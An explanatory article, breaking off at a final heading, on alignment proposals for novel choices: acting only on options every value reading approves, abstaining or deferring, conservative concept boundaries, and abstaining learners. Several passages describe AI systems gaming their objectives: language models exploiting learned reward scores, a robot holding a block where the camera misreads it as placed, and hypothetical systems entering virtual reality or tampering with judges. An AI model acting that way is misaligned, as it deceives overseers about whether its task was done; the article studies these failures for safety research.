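# Conservative concept boundaries and abstention when human values do not settle a new choice

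## Acting only on options that every reading of human values approves

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want, often by having them infer human values from examples of what people do or which of two results they prefer. These examples come from situations people have already met. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could produce options nobody has met, such as a pill that abolishes grief, and human values may not settle whether some of them are good. One proposal is that such a system act only on options that would be approved under every plausible account of human values, and otherwise decline, wait or ask.

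A value reading is a description of what people value that fits all the evidence the system has. The proposal is useful only if there are several value readings and they disagree about the options a superintelligence would create. There are good reasons to expect both.

### How several readings survive the evidence

Researchers usually represent a reading of human values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a system might take. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the same human data, even when the data are unlimited. For example, demonstrations cannot distinguish two functions under which an expert would behave identically. This ambiguity often does no harm, because it doesn't matter which function is true when all those that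 fit the data recommend the same act. A system that stays in the environment where it learned can usually tolerate the ambiguity.

The harm comes when the environment changes. Suppose that an act has so far led to outcome A half of the time and to outcome B the other half, and that people's behaviour shows they value the act at 5. Both outcomes might be worth 5, but A might also be worth −90 and B 100, since the average is still 5. If a more capable system then finds a way to bring about A every time, the result is worth 5 on one reading and −90 on the other, and the record doesn't show which is right. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any values we choose for acts whose odds differ in the new environment, some reward function assigns those values and still fits all the old evidence. The theorem covers rewards that depend on where an act leads, and evidence, such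 as demonstrations, that reveals only averages. Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can carry more information. But even unlimited comparisons, from judges whose errors follow a known pattern, fix the reward only for steps that were possible in the environment where the judges made them, which excludes an option that a superintelligence has just invented.

The grief pill case has the same structure. There is plenty of historical evidence that people approve of consoling the bereaved, but consolation has generally eased the mourner's pain, been freely accepted, and left the bond with the dead person intact, all at once. The evidence therefore fits three readings of what matters: how people feel, whether they run their own lives, and their attachment to one another. The pill separates the features that consolation has usually combined.

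In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith compares moral systems to railway lines that share a stretch of track, an image he borrows from the writer Scott Alexander. In the San Francisco area, any train will do between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one line runs to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all condemn stealing from the poor, partly because people built them to fit the same familiar cases, but at their limits they recommend very different worlds. Carlsmith does not treat this as proof, and says that people who rely on the argument still have to say much more about when and why two nearly matching value systems diverge.

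Current language models provide some evidence about the mechanism. Developers train them against a learned score that stands in for human judgement. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the model's outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score stops tracking quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive and overlong answers among the results. People know that they dislike such answers, so the training failed to capture a verdict that already exists. These cases support the claim that a strong search finds the places where a good fit to the data breaks down, but they do not show how often people have no verdict to learn.

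### The rule and a worked example

Let V be the set of value readings that the evidence leaves standing, let v(x) be the score of option x under reading v, and fix a threshold t. Then x is an approved option if

$$\min_{v \in V} v(x) \ge t,$$

that is, if its lowest score over all the readings reaches the threshold. The system may act only on approved options. Otherwise it abstains, which means that it does not itself choose among the contested options.

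If V contains the true reading, every option on which the system acts scores at least t on it, because an option's score on the true reading cannot be below its lowest score over V. This guarantee no longer holds if V lacks the true reading, which might well happen in practice. The closest thing to V in current engineering is an ensemble, a group of reward models used together. The review of earlier work in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that ensembles make systems more robust in unfamiliar conditions, though some blind spots remain for an optimiser to exploit.

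Suppose a medical AI has three readings left, one for welfare, one for autonomy and one for human attachment, and three options: release a new antibiotic, release the grief pill, or do nothing. The scores are illustrative.

| Option | Welfare | Autonomy | Attachment | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Grief pill | 30 | 4 | −8 | about 8.7 | −8 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

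A system that picks the option with the highest average score releases the pill. With a threshold of 0, the approval rule excludes the pill because it scores −8 on the attachment reading. Doing nothing and the antibiotic both pass, so the system also needs a way to choose among approved options. The antibiotic has both the higher average and the higher minimum score of the two, so the system would choose it by either measure.

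Someone who thinks the three readings are equally likely can defend the average. The pill has the higher expected score, and refusing it gives up an enormous gain on one reading to avoid a moderate loss on another. This defence requires the 30 and the −8 to be in the same units, which is hard to establish. Skalse and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of someone's preferences between gambles does not fix the zero or the unit of the total reward. Dividing the welfare scores by ten doesn't change what the welfare reading prefers, but the pill then scores 3, 4 and −8, and its average drops to about −0.3 while the antibiotic's is 4.6. The approval rule avoids this problem when every reading scores doing nothing at 0 and the threshold is also 0, because approval then depends only on the sign of each score, which a change of units cannot alter. With any other threshold, the units matter.

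Lazzati and Metelli (2025) developed the closest formal relative of the rule in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. From the set of all reward functions consistent with the feedback, which further feedback can only narrow, they pick the option whose worst loss is smallest. If even this loss exceeds a limit fixed in advance, they say, one has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee, which amounts to abstention. For planning, however, they measure loss as the shortfall from the best option available under the same reading, and with the numbers above this reverses the choice. The antibiotic falls 22 short of the pill on the welfare reading. The pill's largest shortfall is 14, on the attachment reading, where it scores −8 against the antibiotic's 6. If it had to pick one of the three options, a system that minimises the worst shortfall would release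 the pill. The approval rule's caution therefore comes as much from comparing each option with doing nothing as from considering the worst case.

### Declining, waiting and deferring

The system could abstain from making the pill in three ways. It could decline and treat the matter as closed. It could wait for more evidence about what people value. Or it could defer to an overseer (a human or a trusted policy) that answers when the system asks.

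Each form of abstention leads to a default action, which is whatever happens while the system does not choose. Here the default is doing nothing, so people go on grieving as they do now. This continues permanently if the system declines, until some later date if it waits, and until an answer comes if it defers. A system that defers also needs a default in case no answer comes. The score of 0 is a baseline and does not mean that the default is harmless. In an epidemic, doing nothing would still score 0 even if thousands died, and a vaccination programme that scored 500, 300 and −1 under three readings of human values would fail the test because of the −1.

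Which form of abstention suits a case depends on whether people already have a view. If they do and the system merely lacks it, the system can ask. If nobody has a settled view, as with abolishing grief, an overseer who answers at once is guessing too, and waiting is more useful. Instead of abstaining, a system can also try to settle the new case by reasoning. The researcher Stuart Armstrong works on what he calls concept extrapolation, which means extending an AI's concepts sensibly to situations unlike the old ones, such as deciding whether a novel combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers this work. When extrapolation succeeds, fewer readings stay in V and the system has less reason to abstain. When it fails without anyone noticing, the system drops a reading that it should have kept.

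### Where the idea came from

The idea predates its formal versions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a first superintelligence carry out what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster, but only so far as those wishes agreed. Where those wishes were too unpredictable or self-contradictory, the system was to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He also wanted the process to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'", so that blocking something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

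Around 2016 he returned to the theme in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. The page describes simple rules that fit the known good examples of a thing and let in as little else as possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) had questioned parts of it in the comments by March of that year. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda, then listed two relevant problems among its eight: how a system can notice that its training data do not settle a case and ask the user, and how it can learn concepts that exclude strange edge cases. It suggested combining the two by having the cautious concept cover only the instances that the system considers unambiguously positive, which comes close to the approval rule. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism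 About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, mathematically analysed an agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible models and sometimes lets a mentor choose. Their agent is unsure how the world works but takes its reward signal as given. Lazzati and Metelli applied worst-case reasoning to uncertainty about the reward itself.

### Two objections

Critics can object that the rule forbids everything. Adding a reading to V can shrink the set of approved options but never enlarge it. If we add a fourth reading, on which any new drug that destroys microbes does a slight wrong to nature, and the antibiotic scores −1 on it, the rule rejects the antibiotic as it did the pill, and only doing nothing remains. The acts that would make a superintelligence worth having tend to have wide effects, and the wider the effects, the easier it is to find some reading that counts one of them as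 a loss. Taylor and colleagues met a version of the problem in the learning of concepts: a system with too narrow an idea of a screwdriver might report that it could make no new ones. The set of approved options therefore depends heavily on which readings count as plausible enough to enter V, which the rule does not specify.

The other objection is that a system bound by the rule cannot compete with systems that are not. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* wrote that conservative generalisation leaves a system "at a significant disadvantage relative to a non-conservative agent". *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that if the system holds back because it finds no reliable collective wish, other groups could still create superintelligent minds by other methods. In the medical example, a rival system that went by averages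 would release the grief pill, so the cautious system's refusal would only delay it.

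## Conservative concept boundaries

The approval rule compares options that a system has already thought of, but the system also has to know what people want it to make. For this, Yudkowsky's Arbital page describes a conservative concept boundary, a simple rule that admits little beyond the known examples.

Suppose someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. Several rules fit all seven answers.

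| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Simple | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | No limit | Yes | No |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly less | Slightly more |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | Yes |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule settles on "all odd numbers" and then accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which resemble the examples only in being odd. A system that used the bare list could never produce a new instance. Yudkowsky wants a rule something like those in the middle rows. He does not say how much extra complexity is worth accepting to exclude one more number, and the answer depends partly on what the learner already knows. A commenter on Arbital doubted that "primes from 3 to 19" was simple, because seven answers hardly justify bringing in the definition of a prime.

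### When a narrowest rule exists

Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, give a precise version of the idea from learning theory. The class of candidate rules is fixed in advance, and a rule is consistent if it agrees with every labelled example. A consistent rule is the least one if every other consistent rule accepts everything it accepts. Among rules of the form "odd numbers from a to b", the least one for the seven answers is "odd numbers from 3 to 19". If the class also contains every finite list, the least one is the list of those seven answers. The choice of class therefore determines whether the rule extends beyond the examples, which is the role of simplicity in Yudkowsky's definition.

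A least consistent rule has no false positives, meaning that it never accepts something that is not an instance, provided that the true rule is in the class and the labels are correct. The true rule agrees with the examples, so it is one of the consistent rules and therefore accepts everything that the least one accepts. The guarantee holds for any new case, however little it resembles the examples. Like the approval rule's guarantee, it fails if the true rule is not in the class.

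Some classes have no least rule. For example, two half-planes can contain the same positive points but have boundary lines tilted differently, so that neither half-plane lies inside the other. Upright rectangles do have a least rule, the tightest rectangle around the positive points. Sharma and Sun cite an earlier theorem that learning without false positives is possible exactly when a least rule always exists and there is a limit to how many points the class's rules can label in every possible way.

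Sharma and Sun's own results concern people who respond to a classifier. Suppose a school publishes an admission cutoff and students just below it study until they reach it. If real competence starts at 70 and the school publishes 65, a student at 60 may work up to 65 and get in unqualified. If the school publishes 75, a student at 72 has to study a little more, which Sharma and Sun do not count as an error. So only a cutoff that is too low encourages people to stop before they are qualified. An AI that looks for the easiest way to satisfy a concept also moves towards the boundary, which is a reason to prefer narrow concepts for AI too, although Sharma and Sun do not model that kind of search.

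### Smiles, burritos and their causes

An early proposal for aligning AI was to train it on smiling faces as examples of its goal. The simplest concept that fits such examples may be little more than a curved shape. A powerful system could then turn all the matter within reach into molecule-sized smiley faces, since it can make far more of those than of whole people. A system with a conservative concept might accept only smiles on people who are feeling pleasure. Yudkowsky claims only that this is closer to the intended goal, and a system could still satisfy it by giving people heroin.

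His second case is a burrito that has to be safe to eat. Someone shows the system five burritos and five other objects. If none of the other objects is poisoned, the simplest rule for telling the two groups apart won't mention poison. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example may teach the system to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding ricin may still leave out radioactive iodine. People would have to think of every way a burrito can kill. Yudkowsky hoped that a narrow rule would exclude some of these dangers without anyone having to list them, because the positive examples happen not to be poisoned or defective in any other way.

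The concept has to cover burritos themselves, not images of them. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can produce the same image, so a concept based only on camera data cannot exclude the poisoned one. A commenter on Arbital relayed a real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group demonstrated putting a block into a slot, trained a robot to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, where it appeared on camera to be inside it. The commenter thought the group had fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints.

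Adding sensors helps only until a system can fool them all. Taylor and colleagues therefore asked how a system could learn a goal about the world itself. In their example, the system knows one state G in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room. They propose compressing each state S into a short description φ(S) and scoring the state by its closeness to G:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2.$$

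The description must then distinguish a real sandwich from a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing φ so that it predicts future observations well, because moving the camera would expose the photograph. This fails if the system plugs itself into a virtual reality where every future observation matches what a real sandwich would produce. They tentatively suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual reality, the system could still back out and find no sandwich, so φ would be far from G and could not jump close to it on entry. They say the approach still needs formal work.

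### Conservative planning

A safe kind of product can come from a dangerous process, so conservative planning extends the preference for familiar things to the steps of a plan. A system that plans conservatively would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, because people usually make burritos that way, and would not build nanomachines to assemble one. Arbital also gives the example of a video game in which an AI watches people walk about and then has to move a box across a room. A conservative plan keeps the AI's character on the ground even if it can fly.

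Conservative concept boundaries are meant to catch what other safeguards miss. Suppose engineers tell a system to paint cars pink with few side effects, but their measure of those effects has a loophole. A plan that exploits it might include taking stars apart to make more cars and paint. Nothing in the approved plans resembles that step, so the system would not take it automatically.

Sometimes the unfamiliar plan is better in other ways, for instance because every familiar plan has larger side effects. In this case, Yudkowsky suggests that the system mark the unusual step and show it to a human before acting, which makes the plan's safety depend on how well people check. The system therefore needs to recognise unusual steps even when it can't avoid them.

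More recent work builds a similar preference into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that assigns negative value to novelty, on the grounds that unfamiliarity is a sign of both environmental hazards and misalignment with people. The paper also argues that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety without some outside guidance.

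### Penalties, typical cases and likely cases

Several readers of the Arbital page thought that the idea was already familiar from machine learning. One proposed that a conservative concept is just what a classifier learns when false positives are very expensive, and gave a loss for it to minimise:

$$100(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FP} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FN} + \lambda R.$$

FP is the share of non-instances that the classifier accepts, FN is the share of instances that it rejects, R measures complexity, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity counts. If we ignore complexity, such a classifier accepts an object only if objects like it are more than 100 times as common among instances as among non-instances.

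In the number example, this loss picks "all odd numbers" over "odd numbers from 3 to 19". FP and FN are zero for both concepts on the seven answers, so only complexity separates them. A penalty on false positives works only on the kinds of negative example that someone has supplied, and in the burrito example nobody had supplied all the poisons. To produce a conservative concept, the loss would also have to count false positives over unlabelled things, presuming that most of them are negative. A reply in the same thread argued that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so a useful proposal has to state how it will do so when the examples are ambiguous in ways that nobody has noticed.

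One-class classification learns a boundary from positive examples alone and treats anything unlike them as suspect. This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea, but one-class methods usually judge a thing by how common it is among the examples, so they can reject a rare but genuine instance. They also do not require a simple rule that a person could state. A conservative concept also uses negative examples when they are available.

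Christiano (2016) preferred a different formulation, in which the system keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and makes the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this would produce ordinary burritos. If the examples contrast stale burritos with fresh ones, the system might push freshness far beyond anything people have eaten.

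Whether the system chooses an ordinary burrito depends on which hypotheses it considers. Suppose it gives 90 per cent to "fresher is never worse" and 10 per cent to "a burrito can be too fresh". An ordinary fresh burrito has probability 1 of being a burrito, because it counts as one on both hypotheses, while an absurdly fresh one has probability 0.9, so Christiano's rule chooses the ordinary one. Without the second hypothesis, the rule gives the system no reason to avoid the absurdly fresh one. Yudkowsky granted that fitting many hypotheses well at once might amount to conservatism, which is close to the approval rule applied to concepts. He also worried that a system might model how people recognise burritos and build a strange object whose appearance made them certain it was a burrito.

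In another comment, Christiano (2016) questioned whether anyone needs to work on conservatism directly. He had no hope that a system would extend the word "burrito" to new cases as people intend. But if people have a judge, a procedure they can run to decide whether something is a burrito, then a system rewarded by the judge can learn "definitely a burrito" by itself and will have an incentive to stay within that concept. Yudkowsky objected that this seemed to assume a judge that the system could not tamper with and whose builders knew every poison. Christiano answered that the judge might only have to be modestly more powerful than the system. It could check 1 per cent of cases with 50 times the system's resources, and inspect each step before the system takes it. He still regarded finding a strategy that lets the judge win as the biggest open problem in his approach.

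A judge can determine whether a burrito is poisoned, but like any overseer, it would be guessing about the grief pill. A narrow concept boundary at least excludes the pill.

### Attempts to build the idea

Taylor and colleagues argued that a system given 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects as examples should make a fairly average screwdriver, even if very tiny ones are cheaper. They drew on a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell that a system that optimises some features of a thing will often push the features it ignores to extremes.

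Taylor and colleagues found problems with the obvious methods. A system that makes whatever a classifier scores highest ends up with strange objects, much as strong optimisation against a learned score produces strange outputs from language models. Adding those objects to the training data still leaves others that the system can find. Inferring a goal from demonstrations also tends to produce a simple boundary between examples and non-examples, with the highest score at an extreme. Training a maker against a critic that learns to distinguish its products from real examples can fail because distinguishing objects is easier than making them. For example, the critic may reject every screwdriver if the maker lacks the exact shade of paint. Taylor and colleagues suggested identifying the important features of the examples and making new objects that match on those features, but they noted that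 the system identifying the features may have strange blind spots of its own. They also left open whether "conservative concept" names a single natural kind.

The idea has had little direct follow-up. The *Conservatism (AI)* topic page on the Alignment Forum, a research website, is a stub that lists seven posts, the newest about four years old. Two proposals on the same site change the idea in useful ways.

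Armstrong's plan, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, responds to earlier methods for stopping AI systems from causing side effects. In one test of those methods, an agent should reach its goal without knocking a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt. In another, it should take a vase off a belt before the vase smashes, and should not put it back afterwards to restore the original state. Armstrong objected that the methods discourage change by formula, without regard to which changes people mind. His agent would watch many simulated worlds in which things go acceptably, and learn that people usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts. He expected this agent to be far too conservative. For example, an AI surgeon trained this way might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. The next stage would relax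 the caution while keeping as much of the protection as possible, but the plan does not include a method for this.

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes considers AI designed like the human brain. He describes such a system as assembling plans from familiar pieces. A plan to put on a sock, for example, combines hand movements, foot movements and an idea of how socks stretch. The system has learned to predict a reward for each piece, even if it has never assembled that exact plan. These predictions conflict when the predicted reward is very high for one piece and very bad for another, as with a plan to fill the universe with matter arranged for maximum pleasure.

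Engineers could combine the predictions by taking their maximum, mean, minimum, or something in between. Taking the minimum gives every piece a veto, and Byrnes adds that doing nothing must then be acceptable by default. Alternatively, engineers could pause the system, suppress each side of the conflict in turn, look at the resulting thoughts, and reinforce the side they prefer. Byrnes calls the post half-baked speculation and does not know where to set the threshold. If it is too strict, the system does nothing, and if it is too loose, the system misses important conflicts.

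The veto responds to conflicting values, while Arbital's boundary responds to unfamiliarity, so a new plan can pass the veto if the system rates all of its parts as good. But parts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but washing a floor with a mixture of them gives off toxic gas. A system that did not know this would find no conflict, so the veto would not stop the plan.

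### Filters that learn only what is safe

The closest tests in trained systems come from safety filters for language models. Most filters learn from examples of harmful text, but Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, trained theirs on only harmless prompts, about 40,000 of them. They used three existing models to represent each prompt as a point in space, measured where a new prompt lay relative to nearby harmless ones, and flagged it if it was atypical. When they set the filter to catch 95 per cent of the posts in a collection of offensive language, it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts. Every existing filter they compared on this collection wrongly flagged more than half of them.

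That result supports drawing a boundary around good examples without listing the bad ones. But the harmless prompts in the test came from the same kinds of sources as the training prompts, so the result does not show what happens to new kinds of harmless prompts.

### A first vaccine

Suppose a medical AI learns what a good medicine is from thousands of treatments, all given to people for an illness they already have. Someone then proposes the first vaccine, a weakened germ given to healthy people. A narrow boundary excludes the vaccine only because it is new. If it is safe and voluntary, it could be a good choice under the welfare, autonomy and attachment readings from the earlier example, so the approval rule might permit it.

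Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured the same kind of error in six language models. They recorded each model's internal activity on roughly 206,000 safe examples, grouped the examples into clusters, and flagged inputs that lay far from the nearest cluster. Their two methods mostly did well on the five larger models, where the chance that a random harmful input looked less typical than a random safe one was between 0.86 and 0.94. For a filter trained on labelled harmful text, that chance was 0.97 or more.

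They then added two kinds of harmless text that were not in the training set, everyday sentence completions and requests for help. The false alarm rate on harmless text now ranged from 12 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. On three of the six models, harmful inputs looked more typical overall than harmless ones.

A few labels fixed most of this problem. When Chen and colleagues adjusted each cluster's scores using 1 per cent of the harmful text and 1 per cent of the new harmless text, false alarms fell to at most 4.1 per cent. In the vaccine case, the equivalent would be a person telling the system that a few unfamiliar treatments are good. This works only when people can judge a case once they examine it, and a system that measures only unfamiliarity cannot identify those cases.

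### A poison that no feature records

Suppose a burrito contains a toxin that the system cannot represent. The system describes the poisoned burrito and an otherwise identical safe one in the same way, so every possible rule treats them alike. Even the most conservative rule, a list of the five approved burritos, accepts a poisoned copy of one of them. The system needs a better description of the world to tell the two apart, because narrowing the boundary cannot do so.

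Ganguly and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. They took pairs of responses from a public collection of human preferences and treated the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as harmful. No method did much better than chance at telling them apart. The two responses often differed by a phrase or a single word, and the preferred ones contained a lot of toxic material. The filter did much better on harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, almost always ranking them as less typical than genuine harmless prompts. Such a filter can therefore catch disguised requests if its features still capture the difference and the safe examples contain no harmful material.

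Conservative planning offers some protection that the boundary does not. A system that makes burritos in the ordinary way, with ingredients from a shop, will poison people about as rarely as ordinary cooks do, even if it cannot detect the toxin. It loses this protection if it starts choosing suppliers or recipes by a criterion that happens to favour the toxin.

### Searching for the worst thing inside

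A strong search can turn a rare error into a near certainty. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the objects inside the boundary is dangerous, and that the dangerous ones are cheapest to make. A system that picks an object at random from inside the boundary makes a dangerous one 0.1 per cent of the time. A system that compares N random candidates and makes the cheapest does so with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N,$$

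which is about 63 per cent for 1,000 candidates and more than 99.9 per cent for 10,000. The boundary is equally accurate in both cases. Making it ten times as accurate only means that the search needs ten times as many candidates to do the same damage.

Yudkowsky acknowledges this danger on Arbital. If safety depends on a narrow concept, the concept must have no loopholes that a powerful search could find, and he was unsure whether any simple rule meets that standard. Staying near the centre of the approved examples would help, as would choosing less aggressively among them. He also suggested a stricter definition that would reject an object if it were the only one inside the boundary with some special property the search was looking for. This would rule out a dangerous burrito that was uniquely cheap, for example. However, he noted that any event a system plans is already special because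 the system planned it, and a definition that caught every such event would exclude everything the system could do.

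## Telling an ambiguous value question from a merely new one

A filter that measures only unfamiliarity blocks the first vaccine as readily as the grief pill. The approval rule needs a test for value ambiguity, which occurs when plausible readings of human values lead to conflicting verdicts on a case. A medical AI can meet cases that are only new, only ambiguous, both or neither.

| Case | Familiar? | Do value readings agree? | What the system should do | What it does if it relies on a novelty detector |
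|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers after an operation | Yes | Yes | Act | Act |
| Euthanasia for a dying patient who asks for it | Yes | No | Abstain | Act |
| A new antibiotic | No | Yes | Act | Abstain |
| The grief pill | No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

The detector gets two of the four cases wrong. It flags the antibiotic needlessly, and it lets the system decide about euthanasia, which doctors, courts and families have argued over for so long that a large training set will contain many examples. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, 900 resemble the painkillers, 50 euthanasia, 40 the antibiotic and 10 the pill. A perfect novelty detector flags 50 cases, 40 of them needlessly, and misses 50 of the 60 contested ones. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, because a typical euthanasia case lies so far inside the data that any threshold strict enough to flag it would also flag many routine treatments.

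### Uncertainty that more answers would remove

Distance from the training data reveals little about verdicts, so a system also has to compare the hypotheses that fit its data. Let $p_h$ be the probability, according to hypothesis h, that a person approves of some option, and let a bar stand for the average over hypotheses. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer. It is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

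$$H(\bar p) = \big[H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p_h)}\big] + \overline{H(p_h)}.$$

The bracketed part comes from disagreement among the hypotheses, and more data can remove it by showing which one is right. The other part would remain even if the system knew the right hypothesis. Here are the medical cases with two equally likely hypotheses and illustrative probabilities.

| Case | Approval under hypothesis A | Approval under hypothesis B | Total (bits) | From disagreement | Would remain |
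|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Euthanasia | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grief pill | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A system that checks only for disagreement among its hypotheses misses the ambiguity of euthanasia, because both hypotheses correctly predict that people split evenly. It has to track both parts of its uncertainty, because they call for different responses. Asking people may settle the question about the pill but won't settle the one about euthanasia. If the system asks 100 people about the pill and they split evenly, its total uncertainty stays near 1 bit, but nearly all of it is now the part that further answers cannot remove.

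That remaining part is only a rough guide to contested values, because people may also split when some of them answer carelessly or the question leaves out a fact. "Should the nurse raise the morphine dose?" will divide people who would all agree once they knew how much pain the patient was in. The opposite error happens if developers keep only the majority answer to each question. A 60–40 split on euthanasia then enters the training data as a plain yes, and both parts fall towards zero.

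### Noticing that the examples leave a question open

In *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked what distinguishes a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry from a yellow carrot. The first three are red fruits, but they are also red objects, so a learner that has seen only these examples should notice that it cannot classify a red brick. Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification.

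Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parable about the US army, which built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to judge brightness. They wanted a classifier that would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user about them.

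Active learning, in which a system chooses which examples people label, partly achieves this. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and looks for an example on which they disagree, such as an American tank in sunshine. One label then eliminates the brightness hypothesis. But the system must already have a hypothesis about brightness, and Taylor and colleagues say that getting the right variables is difficult in practice. Most of the theory also assumes that later examples come from the same source as earlier ones, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they knew about the classifier. An AI that invents options has this problem too, because its own actions change the cases it meets.

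*Reliable prediction*, a post on predicting human answers, adds that an active learner may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones. One remedy is to draw questions only from a realistic model of what people ask. In the medical example, this would tend to exclude questions about the grief pill until someone had invented it.

### Learning that never guesses

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for learning. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, one of which is true, and an adversary picks each question. The learner must either answer accurately, within a set margin, or answer "I don't know" and then observe the correct answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. Both the chance of failure and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below set limits.

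Their opening example shows how a case can be new without being ambiguous. An agent moves through a network in which each link has three known features, and the cost of a link is a weighted sum of its features. The agent doesn't know the weights, but it has learned that a link with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It has never used a link with features (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second link's features from the first's gives (0, 1, 1), so the new link must cost 2, whatever the individual weights are. The agent can't yet work out the cost of a link with features (0, 0, 1).

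Distance from past cases would be a poor guide to ambiguity here. A link with features (100, 100, 100) would be far from anything the agent had seen, but it would certainly cost 300. A link with features (1, 1, 0) differs from each known link in only one feature, yet its cost is undetermined. These conclusions assume that costs are weighted sums of the features, which lets the agent extrapolate that far.

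For a finite class and noise-free answers, the learner can use a simple procedure:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits all the answers so far.
2. If they all give the same answer to the next question, give that answer.
3. Otherwise say "I don't know", observe the correct answer, and delete every hypothesis that got it wrong.

A learner rules out at least one hypothesis each time it says "I don't know", so if it starts with N hypotheses, it says this at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there without a second patron, the peacemaker. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker. The bar's owner therefore says "I don't know" at most 89 times before predicting every fight correctly.

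This procedure is close to the approval rule, since both act only where every surviving hypothesis allows it. But avoiding all mistakes can require many abstentions. Suppose the true rule requires some unknown set of yes-or-no features to be present together. A learner that may guess needs to make at most one more mistake than there are features. Li and colleagues showed that a learner that may never be wrong sometimes has to answer "I don't know" a number of times that grows as 2 to the power of half the number of features, which is on the order of a million for 40 features. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studied learners between these extremes, which may make some mistakes so that they abstain less often.

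The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be in the class. If the class is finite, the learner can sometimes discover that the true hypothesis is missing, because it ends up deleting every hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues describe a later version that tolerates some gaps in the class, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for weighted sums. They wanted a learner that would notice patterns none of its hypotheses could explain and flag its own predictions.

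For value questions, the more serious difficulty is the assumption that someone can supply the correct answer. Suppose the medical AI starts with the welfare, autonomy and attachment readings and asks a person about the grief pill. The person has no settled view but says "release it". The system deletes the attachment reading, which scored the pill at −8, and nothing left in its calculations represents the mourner's bond with the dead. With three readings, it can ask at most twice before it stops asking. The limit on "I don't know" answers is an advantage when the question has an answer, but here it makes the system treat a guess as settled.

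Li and colleagues also handle noisy answers, but their method does not solve the euthanasia case. Their bound requires about 1,060 answers to estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. After that many answers about euthanasia, the learner would estimate that about half of people approve and classify the question as known. It would abstain from acting only if its designers had added a rule to abstain when answers are evenly split.

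### Building rival hypotheses on purpose

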